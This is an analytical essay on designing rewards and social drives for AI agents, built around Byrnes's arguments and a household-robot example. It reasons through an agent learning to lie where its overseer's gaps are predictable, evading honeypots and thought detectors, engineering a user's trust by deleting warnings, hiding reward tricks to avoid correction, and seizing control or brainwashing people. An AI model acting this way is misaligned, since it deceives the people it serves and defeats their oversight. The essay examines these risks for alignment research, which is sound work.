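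A reader objected that an overseer doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit it systematically. Suppose a lie adds 1 to the robot's reward if Ana misses it and subtracts 9 if she catches it. If she catches it with probability $p$, the lie changes the reward by $(1-p) - 9p = 1 - 10p$ on average, which is a gain only when $p$ is below 0.1. If she catches half of all lies, whatever they are about, the robot will learn not to lie. But if she catches half of the lies about the kitchen and only one in a hundred about the study, the robot can gain 0.9 per lie on average by lying only about the study.

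Imperfect oversight therefore teaches concealment only if the agent can also predict where the gaps are. That becomes more plausible as the agent learns more about its overseer, so the objection weakens as agents improve, unless the overseer improves too. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed reward functions that get smarter along with the agent. Byrnes replied that AI assistants would still miss some violations and might be scheming too. The same reader answered that one could begin with a trustworthy human and use each trusted assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid counterargument and revised the passage, though he doubts the method for other reasons.

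Another objection is that an agent should learn "follow the rules" first and keep it, because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes answers that existing systems already learn rules with exceptions. For example, MuZero, a game-playing system, can learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. This reply is convincing as long as the exception brings reward. It is less certain whether the agent will reason about reward at all. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reasoning aimed at reward more likely to take over, and enough diversity compensates even if such reasoning is rare at the start. This favours Byrnes's argument for agents trained on many kinds of task, but the evidence comes only from a toy model.

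The makers could also stage opportunities to misbehave, called honeypots, and punish the robot for taking them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for trying to escape. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will still leave. Byrnes thinks the agent likewise learns that this opportunity was a trap, but not that getting away with things is bad. However, the prisoner wanted freedom before the first punishment, for reasons that punishment can't remove. An agent that had never gained from an undetected violation might have no such desire, so the analogy works only if the first two steps of the argument are true.

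The step from small violations to large ones is the weakest. Byrnes compares it to a child who enjoys climbing a play structure and comes to want to go to outer space. The reader replied that training rewards an agent for what it does over a limited period, so seizing power would have to increase its reward within that period. Byrnes answered that people plan far beyond anything they have experienced, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. That is a fair point about people and the future agents he has in mind, but a Dreamer-style robot's planning horizon depends heavily on a discount factor that its makers choose. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also distinguishes scheming from similar motives. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, so it might cheat Ana today without caring about a copy of itself next year.

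Byrnes also considered the objection that training language models on human feedback has not made them want to escape and launch coups. He replied in 2025 that those models got most of their abilities from imitating human text, and that training on human feedback was too weak a form of reinforcement learning to produce new plans. Training on tasks with checkable answers had already produced models that often lied and cheated, and he expected the influence of human text to fade as such training grew. The behavior of models trained on human feedback is therefore weak evidence about agents that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning.

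The modest version of the argument is strong for Ana's robot. If only detected lies reduce its reward, the robot will tend to learn to lie when it can predict that she won't notice. The conclusion about escape and takeover needs further assumptions about how far ahead the agent plans and what its goals are.

The makers might respond by letting the reward function read the robot's latent state and penalize the intention to deceive. But another reader pointed out that an imperfect thought detector has gaps too, and the agent may learn to produce thoughts that look sincere. Byrnes partly agrees. He notes that a curiosity reward isn't behaviourist and still makes the problem harder, and he acknowledges that his essay doesn't explain in detail how other non-behaviourist rewards would avoid his argument.

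### Trust earned and trust engineered

Suppose Ana trusts the robot completely, either because it has kept its promises for a year or because it has deleted every message in which her sister warned her about it. Her trust is real in both cases, and a perfect trust detector would output 1 for each, so the reward has to depend on how the trust came about.

Byrnes expects an agent that is learning to predict people's reactions to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest affects those reactions immediately. *Social drives 1* points out that a person can also manipulate an agent that cares about their feelings, by displaying real or acted emotions. For example, Ana could sigh to get the robot to do what she wants.

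One proposal is to judge each action by what Ana would think of it now, not by how she will feel afterwards. If the robot is considering deleting the messages, it asks whether she would approve if she knew. She wouldn't, and it doesn't count that the deletion would make her more trusting. Arbital's *Act based agents* argues that agents of this type should be robust to some errors, since even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. But deciding which of Ana's messages to show her first would take a much better understanding. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes says the idea sounds much simpler than it is, and he doubts that the algorithms Christiano proposed for building such agents would work very well.

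### What a very capable agent would do

A person with strong sympathy and a wish for approval is usually good company, partly because one person has limited power to change other people's feelings. A very capable agent might not have that limit.

Sympathy reward depends on how people feel rather than what they want. Suppose Ana is studying for an exam that matters to her and is miserable every evening. If the robot hid her books, she would watch films and feel better, and its sympathy reward would rise. Byrnes gives human examples, such as slipping antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks or putting them into machines that simulate a pleasant life, against their expressed wishes. He thinks sympathy gives people some motivation to do these things, but that their desire for approval usually outweighs it. An extremely powerful agent motivated only by sympathy might strap everyone to tables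 on heroin drips, or replace humanity with whatever feels the most pleasure.

In people, approval reward leads to a desire for prestige. The things that bring prestige can be nearly arbitrary, since people may value them only because others do. In the extreme case, a superintelligent agent that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then modify their brains so that they could adore it more.

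Both extremes come from outcome-directed desires, which are about how the world ends up. Byrnes calls these desires consequentialist. Other desires are conduct-directed, meaning they concern how one acts along the way. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. The customer is wasting money if they care about which pizza they end up with, but getting what they want if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth.

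Byrnes suggests giving an agent both kinds of desire by scoring each plan on its result and on whether people will remain in control. The word "remain" matters because an agent that wanted people to be in control eventually could take over now and hand control back much later.

The way the scores combine also matters. Suppose the robot wants the flat clean and wants Ana to stay in charge. Locking her out for the day and cleaning every room scores 1 for the result and 0 for her control. Cleaning around her scores 0.7 and 1. With equal weights, the averages are 0.5 and 0.85, so the robot cleans around her. But if a more capable robot found a plan that scored 10 for the result and 0 for her control, the average would be 5, and it would choose that plan. It would still clean around her only if the result's weight were below about 0.10, compared with about 0.77 before. An average protects Ana's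 control only if the result score has an upper limit or its weight is small enough for the best plan the robot could find.

### Whether good conduct needs an audience

Byrnes hopes that pride could supply the desires about one's own conduct, since a proud person wants to be honest and not only to see certain results. The pessimist and the optimist in his 2026 dialogue disagree about whether this would last in an agent far more powerful than the people around it.

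The pessimist argues that approval keeps people cooperative because they have comparable power and can shame one another, so it will fail between a superintelligence and humanity. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him because getting caught is at least faintly plausible. A superintelligent agent could find lies for which the idea of getting caught made no more sense than "a static spinning spherical octagon", and then nothing would deter it.

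The optimist asks Byrnes to look more closely at his own reactions. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he is hardly bothered by annoying someone with a disagreement when he is confident that he is right. If he simply feared disapproval, annoying someone would bother him more. He seems to fear failing to be honest and correct, which is part of how he sees himself. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, who doesn't exist and so can't be brainwashed. On whether power corrupts, the optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

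Byrnes concludes that some motives of this sort would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they arise only in certain setups. His evidence is mostly introspection, and he says his own case may not be typical. Lee's power was also far from absolute, as the optimist admits. The pessimist's point about real-world anchors remains unanswered, since an agent's pride may drift if it never meets real disapproval again.

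The pessimist also worries that outcome-directed desires will gradually override conduct-directed ones. An agent that respected social norms but wanted maximal pleasure could gradually shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted. The optimist replies that an agent proud of its conduct could notice this pattern and object to it. The pessimist says this is inconsistent, since conduct-directed desires are now supposed to cover the distant future too. The optimist then argues that unlimited sympathy would override every other motive and negligible sympathy would have no effect, so some strength in between must influence the agent without dominating it. The pessimist mostly agrees, but says this doesn't help much if nobody knows the right strength. The cleaning example shows that the right strength can also change as the agent becomes more capable.

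What an agent takes pride in also matters. Byrnes describes two ways someone might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" pathway, he takes up wine because people he admires think highly of it. In the "desire-first" pathway, he already loves wine, comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then takes pride in being like them. Byrnes distrusts the person-first pathway for an AI because people may sometimes approve of the agent when it isn't being honest. He prefers to start from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, which he thinks could lead to pride in telling others the truth.

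Byrnes admits that he is hazy about the mechanism, and that no one would propose such a convoluted design without having seen a human. He takes it seriously mainly because something like it seems to work in people. A reader commenting on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* questions this reason. If acting only as others would approve makes people less effective, as Byrnes expects it would make an AI, then the human example doesn't show that the problem can be solved.

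### Scoring the rewards

The same pairs of cases can test the other social rewards, and so can observers' ratings of the robot's behavior.

Influence does worst because it measures only how strongly others' actions respond to the robot's. It would exclude a teddy bear, which never acts, but a robot vacuum cleaner that turned whenever the robot blocked its path would count as much as Ana. Welfare weighting, which adds others' payoffs to the agent's own, and inequity aversion both use a list of players, so the designer decides who counts. If the agent could see everyone's true payoffs, harm to Ben would affect the reward wherever he lived. But an undetected lie may not change anyone's payoff, and a payoff contains no information about promises or how Ana came to be satisfied.

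Sympathy can respond to harm out of sight, because it depends on what the agent believes. It doesn't respond to a lie that leaves Ana happy, or to a broken promise that she has forgotten. Approval covers these cases only through pride, in which the robot imagines how Ana would react to what it is really doing. That imagined reaction can produce a negative reward for a hidden lie, a forgotten promise or a deleted message, but the approval the robot actually receives does not.

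A human rater knows that a teddy bear feels nothing, can judge whether Ana is pleased with the robot in particular, and can read Monday's conversation before scoring Friday's. But the rater can judge only from the information they receive, and the robot may learn to manipulate the rater as well. Ratings also have a fault that none of the pairs tests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) points out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. If Ana gave high marks for daily written reports because she thought they kept the robot honest, the robot would learn to value writing reports.

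In the table, "yes" means the reward separates the two cases as the makers want, and "partly" means it does so only under the stated condition.

| Reward | Ana or a teddy bear | Pleased, or pleased with me | Friend harmed out of sight | Promise or no promise | Lying or getting caught | Trust earned or engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Partly: counts anything that reacts | No: ignores pleasure | No: needs a visible reaction | No: ignores promises | No: a lie can influence too | No: manipulation is influence |
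| Inequity aversion | Yes: designer lists the players | No: payoffs have no object | Partly: if it sees their payoffs | No: totals omit promises | No: payoffs can stay the same | No: only payoffs count |
| Welfare weighting | Yes: designer lists the players | No: payoffs have no object | Partly: if it sees their payoffs | No: payoffs omit promises | No: payoffs can stay the same | No: only payoffs count |
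| Sympathy | Partly: if the person detector is right | No: any pleasure counts | Partly: if it doesn't avoid finding out | No: she may have forgotten | No: a hidden lie doesn't hurt her | No: her pleasure is real either way |
| Approval | Partly: if the person detector is right | Partly: on average, through her attention | Partly: through pride | Partly: through pride | Partly: through pride | Partly: through pride |
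| Human ratings | Yes: raters know the difference | Yes: if asked about it | No: unless the rater learns of it | Partly: if the rater sees the record | No: raters see only appearances | No: the robot can manipulate raters |

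## How much social motivation has to be built in

A reward for Ana's trust is hard to write, so it matters whether the robot's makers need one. The robot might come to care about her without one, just from living with people or learning what people have written. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they have different machines in mind. They also use "social" to mean both the ability to understand and deal with people and the motive to treat them well.

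### One reward in a rich world

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the boldest case for building in very little. It hypothesizes that maximizing a single reward can produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence, including social intelligence. It argues that in a rich world even a trivial reward is hard to collect without those abilities. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help it search, and eventually found a pebble-collecting company. Other people are part of such an agent's environment, so it gets more reward if it can anticipate and influence them.

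Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned them all from that one signal. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that games like Go are far narrower than the natural world, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

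Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximization explains social intelligence, and Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to reducing reward to a single number. Even if both objections failed, the makers would have a problem, because the hypothesis concerns ability and not motive. *Reward is enough* includes a squirrel that bluffs about where it has hidden its nuts among its examples of social intelligence, and in the paper's account many different rewards could produce similar abilities. A robot rewarded only for charging might therefore come to understand Ana very well, and would still stop keeping its promises once it found the service hatch.

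Two of the same researchers later addressed motives. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that a single fixed reward doesn't seem enough for an AI that users can steer. They propose a neural network that computes the reward from measurable signals, according to what the user wants. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network. One way to write this is

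$$\max_{\eta}\; U(\pi_\eta), \qquad \pi_\eta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_\eta(x_t)\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the measured signals, $\eta$ is the parameters of the reward network, and $U$ is the user's satisfaction with the resulting policy $\pi_\eta$. This resembles the search for an optimal reward, with the user's satisfaction as the fitness. Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward step by step, for example before a paperclip-making agent used up the Earth's resources, but they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

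Byrnes's reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes a fitness agent that could force its user to exercise by threatening to kill them, or strap the step counter to a paint shaker. Engineers already fix such faults by switching the agent off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work until agents plan well enough to treat the correction as another obstacle.

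Planning further ahead can give an agent more reason to hide what it does. Suppose the robot finds a trick that earns a reward of 1 a day, and Ana would notice and correct it after a week, for a total of 7. If the robot hides the trick, she never notices, but the effort reduces its reward to 0.7 a day. Hiding the trick lowers the robot's total reward over three days, but over a month it raises the total from 7 to 21. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could notice people's distress and change its behaviour to avoid causing it. The agent could also do this by concealing its behaviour, and their proposal doesn't explain what would make it prefer honesty.

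### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

Yann LeCun would hard-wire an agent's basic motives. In the design he proposes in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper, the agent uses a world model to find actions that will keep its discomfort low. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the two modules that compute this discomfort. The intrinsic cost module is fixed and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

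LeCun's intrinsic cost and critic are a reward function and a value function with the signs reversed. He compares the intrinsic cost to the source of pain and hunger, and the critic to the source of fear and elation, in passages that Byrnes quotes in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift. This would stop the robot from rewriting its smile detector, but the robot could still trick the detector by holding up a photograph of a smile.

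LeCun has since named some social motives that he would include. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that AI models should have "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal. His two essential guardrails are submission to humans and empathy, along with many simpler rules such as not running people over, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*. In support, he argues that evolution hard-wired parental care, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

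The simple rules are much easier to hard-wire than the two main guardrails. An engineer can build a detector for a person in the robot's path, but empathy requires an estimate of what the person feels. A fixed module could get that estimate only from learned concepts, so LeCun's design also faces the grounding problem. If the critic learns from the intrinsic cost but never feeds into it, Ana's trust can gain only instrumental value. Byrnes calls LeCun's treatment of the problem "cursory and flawed" but credits LeCun for having a proposal at all.

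LeCun is much less worried. The headline of Forlini (2026) is *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In Seoul that October, he said that recent security incidents involving AI agents had mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026). That may be true of agents that break out of a test environment, but it doesn't help us decide what a hard-wired module for empathy should measure.

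### The case for specific social drives

Byrnes, like LeCun, expects the field to return to reinforcement learning agents with world models. He thinks such agents will be callous unless their reward function contains specific social drives, and that nobody yet knows how to write such a reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he points out that reversing the sign of AlphaZero's reward would make it superb at losing, yet a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be.

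Byrnes argues that social drives don't arise automatically from learning about other people. In his example, an observer without social drives watches a man named Ahmed stand in a queue and learns that people who join it get ice cream. The observer will join only if they already want ice cream, because watching Ahmed taught them a fact without giving them a motive. Learning what Ahmed thinks and feels only adds more facts. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking, and clever sociopaths pass tests of understanding other people's beliefs. If Byrnes is right, the robot could predict Ana perfectly and have no more reason to be kind to her.

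An essay in the magazine Asterisk collects evidence from neuroscience. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues reported that the mouse hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types. These regions include the areas where Byrnes places most of the reward function. We would expect this if many detailed drives evolved there while the cortex evolved to learn. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and company more attractive.

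Songbirds provide the closest parallel to a reward that depends on something learned. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward therefore depends on both the learned song and the social context, but it measures the quality of the song, not another bird's welfare.

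The built-in part of social motivation might be quite small. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a model of infant vision that starts with a detector for one object making another move, and labels the likely mover as a hand. With a built-in face detector, the model can also learn where people are looking, because they tend to look at their hands. A few crude detectors may therefore be enough to start learning social concepts, but connecting those concepts to reward is a separate step.

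One objection is that people may owe their kindness more to upbringing than to innate drives. Readers of Byrnes's essay similarly argued that people learn to drive quickly partly because they already have years of experience and roads designed for them. Kindness also develops in families and under laws that encourage it. Byrnes replies that people absorb a culture selectively, because they want to. They are more likely to try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, and less likely if someone they despise does. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show which drives a machine would need. The Asterisk essay says his proposed circuits are not fully worked out, and that testing them would probably take large brain-mapping projects and several years.

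### Curiosity and empowerment alone

Another view is that a few general drives are enough. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* proposed empowerment as a nearly universal goal that designers would not have to rewrite for each new body or task. Christoph Salge and colleagues later proposed the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, that evolved creatures without a specific goal act as if they were maximizing their empowerment. The same reasoning could also apply to people. Money, knowledge and status all give a person more options, so a single drive might explain why people want all of them. Similarly, the robot would want Ana's trust because she would let a trusted robot do more.

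Empowerment seems much better at explaining ambition than concern for others. People sometimes give up nearly everything else they want for revenge, which empowerment doesn't easily explain because it favors keeping options open. An animal that wanted only empowerment would have little reason to mate. Curiosity has a similar limitation, since Fernando and colleagues' curious agents showed no overall preference for each other over a fixed object.

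The idea works better if the agent empowers someone else. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the influence of a person's actions on what happens next, without inferring the person's intentions. The method scales to complicated environments, so increasing a general quantity can produce useful help. But its designers had to specify whose influence to increase, and choosing the person's builds in a social motive, even though the formula contains no emotions.

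### Empathy by default

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Beren Millidge, 2023) argues that concern for others might also arise from the way a world model stores concepts. A world model that kept "pain that I feel" separate from "pain that someone else feels" would need at least twice the space and twice the data, so an efficient model will use similar codes for both. A reward predictor that has learned to respond to the first will therefore respond to the second as well, and even an agent with a selfish reward function would find another's pain unpleasant. Millidge predicts more empathy towards creatures that resemble the agent.

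Suppose Ben buys a robot identical to Ana's. Ana's robot represents its own charging with two features, "a robot is charging" and "me", and the other robot's charging with "a robot is charging" and "not me". Its reward predictor has one weight for each feature, all starting at 0, and adds up the weights of the active features. Its own charging brings a reward of 1, so after enough experience of it, the weights for "a robot is charging" and "me" are 0.5 each. When it first sees Ben's robot charging, it therefore predicts a reward of $0.5 + 0 = 0.5$, even though its reward function is selfish.

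But no reward arrives when the other robot charges. With a learning rate of 0.25 for each weight, each sighting halves the predicted reward, which falls below 0.02 after five sightings. If the robot keeps experiencing both its own charging and the other robot's, the weights settle at 1/3 for "a robot is charging", 2/3 for "me" and −1/3 for "not me". The predictions are then 1 for its own charging and 0 for the other robot's, so the concern has gone even though the two situations still share a feature with a positive weight.

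Byrnes's core reply in *Against empathy-by-default* is that experience soon corrects an expectation of reward based on resemblance. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta when first seeing it, but only until the first bite. Similarly, a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. Byrnes accepts that the shared concepts last, and thinks they may be an ingredient in real social instincts. The bisimulation condition supports his argument. An agent gets different rewards when it charges and when another agent does, so any latent state good enough for selfish planning has to distinguish the two.

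The concern could last if something prevented the correction. If a gate stopped the predictor from learning whenever another robot charged, and the prediction counted as actual reward, the 0.5 would remain. This is another case of upstream generalization. Byrnes says that anyone who proposes such a mechanism should explain what it is, and that it would then be a specific evolved mechanism, not a by-product.

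A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that the right surroundings might be enough to produce social motivation without extra circuitry, because young social animals do well when those around them do well. Byrnes answers that such lessons fade when circumstances change. Driving was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. A child would likewise lose interest in its parents' happiness once it could support itself.

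Millidge cites experiments in which rats that had watched another rat receive shocks became more sensitive to pain themselves, and rats refused to pull a lever that gave them food if it also shocked another rat. These results show that rats react to each other's pain, but an innate response to a squeak could explain them equally well. Millidge also cites a brain-imaging study in which Israeli and Palestinian adolescents at first responded empathically to people from both groups, then suppressed that response for the other group. By that age, they must have seen many people get hurt without feeling any injury themselves. If the initial response were only a mistaken prediction, learning should have removed it by then. Its survival suggests that something maintains it, which is a problem for the simplest version of empathy by default.

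Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents are the closest test in machines. Agents that could see a partner's hunger but got no reward for relieving it seldom shared food, however long they trained. This favours Byrnes's view, although the agents had no world model in which their own hunger and their partner's might be represented in the same way. An artificial agent may also start with less overlap between self and other than people do. *Niceness is unnatural* suggests that people may use the same mental machinery to model themselves and one another, while an AI might work very differently inside. For example, Ana doesn't charge on a dock, so the robot's good feeling about Ben's robot might never extend to her.

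### Concepts from text, judged against written principles

Byrnes's proposals concern a model-based reinforcement learner with broad human-level abilities, which nobody has yet built. The leading AI systems of 2026 are language-model agents. Language models have already learned concepts such as trust and promises from human writing, and their developers can use those concepts to supply a reward.

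A reader's comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* describes the method. Developers write down principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and another language model acts as a judge, interpreting the principles to produce the training signal. For the household robot, the judge might read a log of the week and the principle "keep your promises, or say in good time that you can't". It could then give Friday's dry plants a low score, even if Ana had forgotten the promise. Nobody has to find the numbers in the robot's latent state that represent a promise, because the judge already connects the word to the situation. The judge can still score only what the log records, and if it reads only outward conduct, Byrnes's argument about behaviourist rewards applies to it.

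Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on human judgement for a different reason. If people score an action before seeing its consequences, the agent cannot discover strategies that are better than people realize. This seriously limits an agent that designs new materials, but it matters much less for promises, since the makers want the robot to keep its word rather than find a clever substitute.

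The best evidence for this approach is that current language models generally treat people decently. Byrnes accepts this, with caveats, as some evidence that they are as decent as they seem. He attributes their behaviour to how they learn. A language model trained to predict the next letter then produces that letter itself, so by learning to predict what people write, it learns to behave as they do. A person who hears a rude remark learns to expect such remarks but doesn't automatically make them. On this account, language models did not need built-in social drives because they copied the behaviour of people who had them.

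Byrnes expects this inheritance to weaken as models get more of their ability from reinforcement learning. The reader who described the method disagrees, and thinks the models' decency depends mostly on the reward, because pretraining on text supplies many possible behaviours, good and bad, and reinforcement learning selects among them. If so, more reinforcement learning need not make models callous, but a bad reward would do more harm.

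### Telling the positions apart

Several of these views are compatible. Byrnes can accept that one simple reward would produce great social ability, because he objects to what the agent would use that ability for. Curiosity can help any of these agents explore. A judge with written principles could supply the user feedback in Silver and Sutton's scheme, or label examples for a learned social drive. LeCun and Byrnes both want a fixed core of motives, and differ mainly over whether learned concepts have to feed into it.

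The remaining disagreement is about what keeps an agent considerate when it has nothing to gain. Suppose Ana moves to another city, but her letters keep arriving at the flat. Forwarding one takes the robot a little energy. Ana will never know who forwarded it, and she can no longer reward the robot.

| What drives the robot | Does it keep forwarding her letters? |
|---|---|
| Charging alone | No, once it learns that forwarding brings no charge |
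| A fixed cost with a trainable critic | Only if a fixed detector responds to what it does |
| A social drive that responds to beliefs | Yes, if believing that she is pleased outweighs the effort |
| Curiosity or its own empowerment | Only while it learns something or gains options |
| Ana's empowerment | Yes, if the letters give her more options |
| A judge with written principles | Yes, if the judge sees it or the trained habit lasts |

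Any of these robots might forward the first few letters out of habit, so that would prove little. Whether it forwarded the hundredth would be more informative, provided it had kept learning throughout. If a robot with only a charging reward were still forwarding letters by then, Byrnes would have to explain why learning had not removed its concern for her. If it had stopped, empathy by default would be hard to defend.

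Researchers could run a version of this test on language models now. They could train copies of one model with the same written principles and the same judge, but with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where a program checks the answer. They would then compare how the copies behave when the judge cannot see them and they could gain by lying. If the heavily trained copies were as honest as the others, that would be good evidence that concepts from text and written principles can be enough. If honesty fell steadily as this training increased, that would support Byrnes's view that the models' decency came from human writing and needs a new source as training moves away from it.
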